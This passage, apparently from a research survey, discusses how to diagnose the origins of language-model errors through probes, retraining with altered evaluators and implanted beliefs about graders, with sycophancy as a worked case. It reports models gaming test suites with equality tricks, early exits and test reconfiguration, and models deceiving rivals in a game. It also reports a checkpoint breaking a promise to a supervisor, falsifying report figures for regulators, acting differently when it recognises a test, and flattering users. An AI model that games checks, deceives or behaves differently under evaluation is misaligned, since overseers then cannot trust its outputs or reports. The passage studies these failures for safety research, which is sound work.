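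In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on questions with known answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for instance, the answer counted as correct was the true sum with its first digit increased by one. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between a probe that followed Bob's errors (an average AUC of 0.53) and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts (0.87), for an AUC of about 0.79.

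This is encouraging, since the probes weren't trained on Bob's prompts and their predictions mostly didn't follow his answers. But Bob's errors followed simple artificial rules, and the same fine-tuning had taught the model the correct answers for Alice. A widespread human misconception is a harder test, because the training data contains people asserting it in many contexts. There may also be no equivalent of the "Alice" prompt that reliably gets the model to give the correct answer.

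Results on more natural material are worse. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested an easy-to-hard probe, trained on simple size comparisons, alongside methods that use no labels. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution cut most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

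The methods were also overconfident. Their scores for political opinions were roughly as extreme as their scores for mathematical solutions that were definitely right or wrong. An extreme score therefore doesn't show that the model has an answer, or even that the question has one.

### When two labels always agree

The human simulator is one case of a wider problem. If two properties have the same value in every training example, the data can't show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is rewarded for telling an ally the true value and a rival the false one. On ally trials, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same.

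A Gemma model learned to answer every rival falsely. A truth probe trained only on ally trials then scored an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The first probe behaved as if it were tracking the answer the model had learned to give. On rival trials that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUC for the answer and its AUC for the truth must add up to one.

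The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including correctly labelled lies, which an investigator may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe could have been detecting information copied from the prompt. The experiment still shows that a score below chance isn't evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

For human error, the equivalent remedy is to include known misconceptions with expert-checked labels. Some can go into the training data, and others can be held back for testing. The investigator then scores the probe on the held-back set twice, once against the truth and once against what most people believe. This can expose a human simulator when experts know about the misconception, but not when they share it.

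### Probes trained without labels

Another approach is to do without human labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and others introduced in 2022, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimize

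(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss on contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would be zero, even though the probe had learned nothing about which answers are true.

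This also happened in practice. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods, which had previously identified whether a review was positive, fell to 50% accuracy. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and not the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.)

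Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem, because the beliefs of a person the model is simulating can be as consistent as the truth. The human simulator problem therefore remains even without human labels.

Later work has narrowed the criticism but not resolved it. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, as its inventors intended. A newer method searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. It does well on some standard tasks, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that it did no better than guessing when the correct labels reflected an arbitrary preference for poems that mentioned the sun. The method can only find concepts that are already salient in the model. Canavan and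 colleagues tried combining many unsupervised probes, and adding labelled easy examples to the unsupervised objective. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

### When a probe finds nothing

A negative result may come from probing the wrong layer. In one version of Jayabahu's game, the model had to infer the secret value by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that changed between prompts. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect deeper in the network. When the prompt stated the value, a probe could read it by layer 4. The last layers are also risky, since Mallen and colleagues found that probes there generalized less predictably than those in the middle. They recommend the earliest layer where the probe's AUC minus 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's.

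A probe's result can also depend on which token it reads and how the prompt is formatted. The third token from the end of a prompt may be part of the question in one model and formatting in another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on plain statements can perform poorly on chat prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their plain-text probes in chat format and found that they still ranked true statements above false ones, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.99. Only the typical level of the scores had shifted, but with a fixed threshold, that shift could have made the probes appear to fail.

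A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. For example, if the model only has a separate signal for each of two conditions, a linear probe can't detect that exactly one of them holds. Small neural networks can learn such combinations, although they did worse than linear probes in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), and Ashuach and colleagues got similar results with both. But a more flexible probe may compute the answer itself from information that the model never combined.

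Finally, there may be too little test or training data. With 50 true and 50 false test statements, a useless probe will have an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests, so a weak signal could easily go unnoticed. A probe with 4,000 weights can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 training examples, including a random one, and what it learns from a few hundred may not carry over to new statements.

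The best safeguard against misreading a negative result is a positive control, in which the investigator uses the same layers, tokens and number of examples to probe for something the model demonstrably knows. If that probe also fails, the original negative result provides little evidence about the model.

### Readable information and used information

A probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, as Li and colleagues did when they made Alpaca more truthful. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another prompt.

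Jayabahu found that a direction can be excellent for reading the truth but poor for changing behaviour. Steering the reward-trained Gemma model with the perfect probe's direction made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals truthful, even when the push was 1.35 times the typical size of the activations. In a Gemma model that was only told to deceive rivals, steering with this direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on trials where the secret value was 1, while the ally-only probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

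An intervention may fail because it was too weak or in the wrong place. In a reward-trained Qwen model, a push of 2.18 times the typical size did raise the share of truthful answers to 57% when 1 was correct. An intervention that seems to succeed may only have made the model favor one answer. For example, adding the same direction to every prompt could make the model say "1" more often, which looks like honesty whenever 1 is correct. The investigator must therefore also check trials where 0 is correct. In the Gemma model told to deceive, the share of truthful answers on those trials stayed at zero.

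Interventions can reveal how a model produces an error. If a shopping assistant claims that a product has a feature it lacks, an investigator could patch in activations from a prompt in which the product does have it. If the claim changes, the assistant was using information about whether the product has the feature. If the claim never changes under patches that affect the assistant's answers to other questions, the assistant may have learned to make the claim regardless of the facts. Customers' ratings could have rewarded either behavior, so the investigator still needs the training comparisons to identify the cause.

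### Minimum controls

A claim that a model encoded the right answer while giving a wrong one needs at least these checks:

1. **Labels and test cases.** Use carefully checked labels, and test on kinds of question that were absent from the probe's training data. Report the number of true and false cases and the uncertainty.
2. **Simpler predictors.** Show that the probe beats a classifier given only the visible text, measures of difficulty, the model's own output probabilities and a probe with random weights.
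3. **Missing context.** Repeat the test without the information needed to answer. Any signal that remains can't come from using that information.
4. **Known misconceptions.** Include cases where most people are wrong, and score the probe against both the truth and popular belief.
5. **Types of error.** Report results separately for errors based on strong associations and for unsupported guesses.
6. **Frozen and refitted probes.** When comparing models or prompts, apply one unchanged probe to all of them and also train a new one for each. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, both kinds were perfect on ally trials, but the unchanged probe scored 0.986 on rival trials and the new one 0.080.

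A claim that a model has special knowledge of itself also requires the comparison with another model's activations, and a claim that the answer is absent requires a positive control. To claim that the model used the information, the investigator has to intervene on the activations, and should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

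## Changing the evaluator, or what the model believes about it

An error that exploits a particular evaluator's weaknesses should change when those weaknesses change, while an inherited error should remain because it has a different source. An investigator can test for this difference by retraining the model with an evaluator that has different blind spots, or by keeping the trained model and changing only what it believes its evaluator rewards.

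### Choosing a replacement evaluator

Retraining with an evaluator that catches the error reveals little about where the error came from. If doctors evaluated the answers and rejected the coughing story, it would become rarer whether the model got it from the web or from hurried raters.

An evaluator that is indifferent to the error is more useful. To build one, the investigator finds the comparisons in which only one of the two answers contains the error and replaces those labels with coin flips. A new reward model learns from the altered data, and a fresh copy of the starting policy trains against it. Here is an invented example in which the finished model makes the error in 20% of its answers:

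| Evaluator used in training | Inherited error | Exploiting error | Amplified bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Indifferent to the error | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| Penalizes the error | 3% | 0% | 3% |

Only the middle row separates all three. The investigator should confirm that the new reward model scores the error and the correct answer equally, because it can still favor a feature that tends to accompany the error, such as a confident tone. An error caused by incapacity would look inherited here, so the checks on information and skill have to come first.

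A replacement evaluator can also have its own weaknesses. If the old error fades and a new one appears where the new evaluator is weak, selection is the likely cause, since there is no reason to expect an inherited error to change with the evaluator.

### Moving the blind spot

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran this experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set. A program could cheat these tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before a test could fail, or adding a file that reconfigures the tests. A complete set of tests served as the gold evaluator.

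By around step 180, about 40% of the model's programs passed the proxy tests but failed nearly all the gold tests. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling it about the change.

| Reward after the switch | Cheating after the switch |
|---|---|
| Only the equality trick still works | 61% of programs used that trick after 60 steps |
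| Only the reconfiguration trick still works | 54% used that trick |
| Only the early exit still works | 49% used that trick |
| Gold tests | All cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps, then to 3% |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% of programs looked like cheating |

In the first three copies, the surviving trick made up 85% to 91% of all cheating. The errors shifted with the evaluator's blind spot, as expected if the evaluator caused them. The low rate in the last row is harder to interpret. Random rewards don't discourage cheating, so the model may have been getting worse at passing the tests by any method.

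In another copy, the researchers used the gold tests for 80 steps and then restored the original reward. Cheating returned to 25% of programs within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time. A low error rate after retraining therefore doesn't show that the model has unlearned the exploit. Training again from the starting policy is a cleaner way to find out what an evaluator selects for. Retraining the finished model instead shows how easily a developer can suppress the error and how easily it comes back.

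### Recognizing what an evaluator will miss

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the weaknesses it was exploiting. At each checkpoint, they showed it a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what might explain any mismatch. Two other AI models graded the replies. The recognition score was the share of cheating programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

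This score passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before cheating reached 25%. It also helped predict later cheating. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with high recognition scores cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%. When the gold tests suppressed cheating, the score stayed near 73%, which may be why the exploit returned quickly.

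The model's reasoning about cheating programs also changed. At step 40, it treated them as correct solutions 82% of the time. By step 200, it did so 14% of the time and acknowledged that the output was wrong 74% of the time. An error can therefore start to earn reward while the model's reasoning still treats it as correct. An investigator who probes only the finished model would find reasoning that acknowledges the error and might wrongly assume that it always had.

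The questions used for the recognition score imply that a program might be cheating. The score also covers only cheating programs, so a model that flagged every program as cheating could score well. It would help to report how often the model also flags honest programs.

The experiment also concerns test programs, not people. To study human raters, an investigator could collect wrong answers that the raters had accepted and others that they had rejected, then have each checkpoint predict which ones the raters accepted. If the predictions improve during training on those raters' verdicts, but not during equally long training on something else, the model has probably learned about the raters' blind spots, though it might not use what it has learned.

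### Changing the belief instead of the evaluator

Retraining can show that an evaluator selected for an error, but it can't show whether the model now makes the error because of what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker behaves just like a model that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so researchers can tell the two apart only by making the grader and the developers disagree.

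Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may infer that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 made this inference and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, describing what a grader rewards, so that the models would absorb the claim as they absorb facts in pretraining. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the grader's preference, because a model could then have copied that behaviour without responding to what the grader rewards.

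Their first version changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and it didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would support the law, and it adopted the style. A model that wants to help users could similarly infer that users share the grader's taste.

The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy reads the reverse. The measure is

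gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate when users want them)

A general preference for comprehensions raises both rates, so it cancels out of the gap between them. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than users. The researchers usually compare log odds instead of rates.

To test the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually pointed to the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

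### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model from a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence over coding style grew during the run, whether it competed with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The relative influence of those three changed much less. The grader's influence clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks.

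They also tested a task with more at stake, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool but needs the tool to finish the job. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
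|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify figures in a report to regulators.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so they don't explain the 87% rate. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty lowered the rate, which suggests that the model had already been acting as if graders care about finished tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets discuss honesty so much. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone.

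The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in which they could earn reward by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the grader's average influence over the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

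The o3 results come from one training run, and the pattern may not be universal. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from the setup.

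### What the belief test can rule out

An exploiting error is defined by its history, so a model can make one without any concept of a grader. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, yet a trait that tended to accompany high quality also spread. Similarly, a shopping assistant could acquire a habit of claiming that products have every feature, and keep it whatever the assistant came to believe about customer ratings.

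If changing the model's beliefs about the grader has no effect, the investigator can rule out grader-tracking but not exploitation. Ruling out even grader-tracking requires a positive control showing that the model recalls the documents during the task, because Højmark and colleagues found that models could answer direct questions about the documents and still fail to use them when writing code.

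Researchers also have to run the test in the right setting. In an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused harmful requests in ordinary conversation. When the researchers announced that they would grade a harmful request and made a grader visible, the model could be led to comply. A belief test run only in ordinary conversation might have missed this.

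Models may also change their behaviour, sometimes for the worse, because they recognize a test. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being evaluated heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to explain part of the difference. Implanting a belief about the evaluator through training documents makes the manipulation harder to spot, but the task can still look artificial.

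Even a positive result doesn't show where the error came from. A model could have learned the coughing story from the web and keep repeating it because it expects graders to approve. If it dropped the story after reading that graders check medical facts, the investigator would know why the error had persisted, but would still need the base model and the retraining experiment to find its origin.

Why the error persists affects how to fix it. Better grading might teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader now checks more carefully, and the error could return wherever the model expects a careless grader. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility, and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an open question whether reward-seeking models are harder to align.

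### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers often train it on a wider range of tasks. This works when the lesson fails on some of the new tasks, but it may not work for reward-seeking, which earns reward wherever the model can guess what the grader wants.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, describes mathematically the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, including reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

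Suppose a training run reinforces 10,000 successful answers, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced at most 10 times. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in both cases, so adding environments favors it over tricks that work in only one.

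*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. The variety required follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

If these predictions hold for large models, the two tests in this section will tend to catch different errors. Narrow training should leave more local habits, which change with retraining but not with new beliefs about the grader, while broad training should leave more errors that change as soon as those beliefs do.

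### From automatic graders to people

The evaluators in these experiments were test programs and a fictional automatic code grader. The retraining test is much the same for human evaluators, except that a different group of raters supplies the new labels.

The belief test is harder to adapt. Raters and users are both people, so a model that learns that raters like confident answers may reasonably infer that users do too. To test for exploitation, the documents would also have to describe what raters overlook, for example that they never open cited sources. Models also usually train against a reward model, so they may have had little chance to form beliefs about the raters behind it.

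Investigators can instead vary the conditions raters work under. They assign the same pairs of answers at random to raters in each condition, then compare how often each group prefers the wrong answer. This is much cheaper than training new models. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong preferences from 50% to 60% requires about 390 independent judgments per condition, and more if each rater contributes many.

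| Change in conditions | Likely cause if raters stop preferring the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes per pair instead of one | They were in a hurry |
| The same time, but with a reliable reference | They lacked information |
| Specialists instead of lay raters | The lay raters lacked knowledge or had different priorities |
| Instructions that put accuracy first | They valued something else more |

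Raters may be unable to find a mistake even with more time, like the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study. So if extra time makes no difference, that doesn't mean the raters knowingly preferred the wrong answer.

If an investigator then trains models on each group's labels, noisier labels can distort the comparison. If attentive raters prefer one answer 90% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives it a lead of about 2.2 points. If hurried raters choose at random in 30% of comparisons and otherwise judge the same way, they prefer it 78% of the time, and the lead shrinks to about 1.3. With the same reward strength, the hurried group's model then trains under weaker optimization pressure, so an error might grow less with worse raters. The investigator can rescale the reward models so that their average leads match on pairs unrelated to the error.

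Working conditions can also shift judgments in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress may change what raters reward. If a quarter of labels come from exhausted raters who choose the more soothing answer 80% of the time, and the rest come from raters who choose it half the time, the overall rate is 57.5%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will only measure that 57.5% more precisely. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no results yet, and most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. An investigator could test the idea by randomizing the order of the pairs and comparing each rater's choices in the first and last hours of work.

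### When the rater wrote the prompt

Experimenters can also vary whether raters judge answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users do when they rate a reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this rewards agreement more than independent labelling does, though their experiments don't test it. Raters who share a user's misconception tend to favour answers that endorse it, and users who rate replies to their own prompts already hold the misconception.

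In a direct test, volunteers would write questions that reveal what they believe. For each question that contains a mistake, the researchers would prepare one answer that agrees with the mistake and one that corrects it, matched for length and tone. The volunteer who wrote the question and several independent raters would then judge both answers. Beforehand, the researchers should also ask the independent raters about their own beliefs, mixing these questions with unrelated ones, because some raters will share the volunteer's mistake.

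If the authors choose the agreeing answer most often, but independent raters who share the mistake choose it just as often, the shared belief is enough to explain the preference. If those raters choose it less often, authorship also has an effect, perhaps because people are reluctant to be corrected. Independent raters who know that the author is wrong may also favour agreement because it seems kinder. Since they already know the facts, a better reference source wouldn't change their labels, but instructions that put accuracy first might.

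## Combining the tests on one failure: agreeing with mistaken users

Sycophancy is a good failure on which to try a whole diagnosis because researchers have already run most of these tests on it. A sycophantic model can adopt a wrong answer that the user suggests, drop a correct answer when the user objects, echo the user's political opinions or flatter the user. The usual explanation is that training increases agreement because raters like it, but these behaviours may have different causes, so an investigator should choose one before starting.

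Agreement is also often correct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that answers 5 is sycophantic, but if the user believes the answer is 6, a model that answers 6 is simply correct. A test needs both users who are right and users who are wrong, because a model that always agrees looks accurate when the user is right.

### Sycophancy before feedback training

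The early findings conflict. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. In 2023, Wei and colleagues saw the same behaviour in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. But also in 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the 2022 opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

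Yao and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. They gave 13 checkpoints from five model lineages multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". A model's lead is the log probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion shrinks the lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

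Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1 in natural log probability. Its tuned version gives them 98% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. If the suggestion reduces both leads by 2, the base model changes its answer but the tuned model doesn't. In the experiment, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, so a tuned model could look less sycophantic just because it was more certain.

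Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by push. The researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions, such as a professor's claim and a claim by a stranger who is usually wrong. Base models and their released descendants ranked the two suggestions the same way in 196 of 200 cases. However, mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. Much of the apparent deference may therefore be a reaction to seeing an option's letter in the prompt.

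Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative answer, the tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

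Some results still conflict. In the single-turn test, base models switched more often than their tuned versions, but Gupta and colleagues found that four of five base models almost never switched. Part of the difference may come from prompt format and how many plain questions the base models could answer.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to follow three open models through training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer under increasingly strong objections. The second measures agreement with opinions, with 50% as the neutral score. The third covers social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

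| Benchmark and model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answer, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answer, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Agrees with opinion, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
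| Agrees with opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, after preference training had finished. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause.

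The base models' high rates of abandoning answers should be interpreted cautiously, since Yao and colleagues found the opposite with short answers and a single objection. In the test that found the high rates, the objections escalated over four levels, base models produced more malformed text, and an AI judge graded it. A base model that loses track of a long argument can look as though it has given in.

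### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human labels favored agreement. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Their predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data.

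Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can amplify a preference that small. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that wins 56% of comparisons has a reward 0.24 points higher than its rival's. At a reward strength of 5, idealized RLHF multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3, which would raise agreement from 10% to 27%.

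We can't tell from the labels alone whether people mistook agreeing answers for true ones or just liked them better. A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to answering this. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd-workers a convincing endorsement of each one alongside a helpful correction. The workers couldn't look anything up, and because they hadn't written the prompts, they had no mistake of their own to defend in the conversation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. That pattern fits a blind spot, although some workers may already have held the misconception.

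The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure makes the reward model look worse than it was, because a bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", while the endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model preferred the endorsement to a helpful correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 considered most likely to be true. The error here could therefore come partly from false beliefs the model had already learned.

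Shapira and colleagues measured public reward models' preference for agreement more directly. They used factual questions in which the user included a mistaken belief or an objection. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones by instructing the same model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. Three reward models trained on human comparisons scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

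So on most prompts these reward models favoured the correction. The 30% to 40% may include some prompts where tone mattered more than agreement. The instruction for writing agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. In one of their example prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that isn't really an error. Rewriting both sets of answers in the same tone and restricting the test to clear factual mistakes would give a better estimate.

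### What happens under optimization

Shapira and colleagues next applied best-of-*n* to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. They had already used answers from a different model to sort the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher. Selection made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement scored higher and less common where correction did, as their covariance theorem predicts. The Llama model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

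The two effects can cancel out. Suppose sycophancy starts at 40% everywhere. Selection then raises it to 60% on the 35% of prompts where the reward model favours agreement and lowers it to 30% on the rest. The average becomes 40.5%, almost unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues saw a similar mixture at Anthropic. Best-of-*n* with the Claude 2 reward model made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated the mistake about the poem more often and gave more flattering feedback on work the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began. The researchers reason that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it.

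The researchers also changed the evaluator. When they put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation that the reward model scored, it consistently selected less sycophantic answers. In a harder test, they drew 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the most difficult misconceptions, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal evaluator that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because it would have had no truthful answer to choose. The difference of about 50 percentage points is therefore due to the ordinary reward model.

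Agreement with mistaken users can grow during preference training even when the evaluator doesn't favor it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 on questions it could answer and then challenged its correct answers. It gave in 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO. Yet the preferred answers in the DPO data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

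The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. For half of the data, Olmo's developers used a large Qwen model to write every preferred answer and a small one to write every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge. DPO trained Olmo to answer more like the large model and less like the small one, so Olmo learned this habit too. Training on this half of the data alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

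They found no clear examples of the behaviour in the data, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce it. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

Here the error grows under optimization even though no evaluator accepts it, much as the habit of copying suggestions did in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. A model can also learn to agree with mistaken users without being trained on examples of it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that learned to confirm wrong answers after training only on arithmetic problems in which the user was right and the model confirmed the answer.

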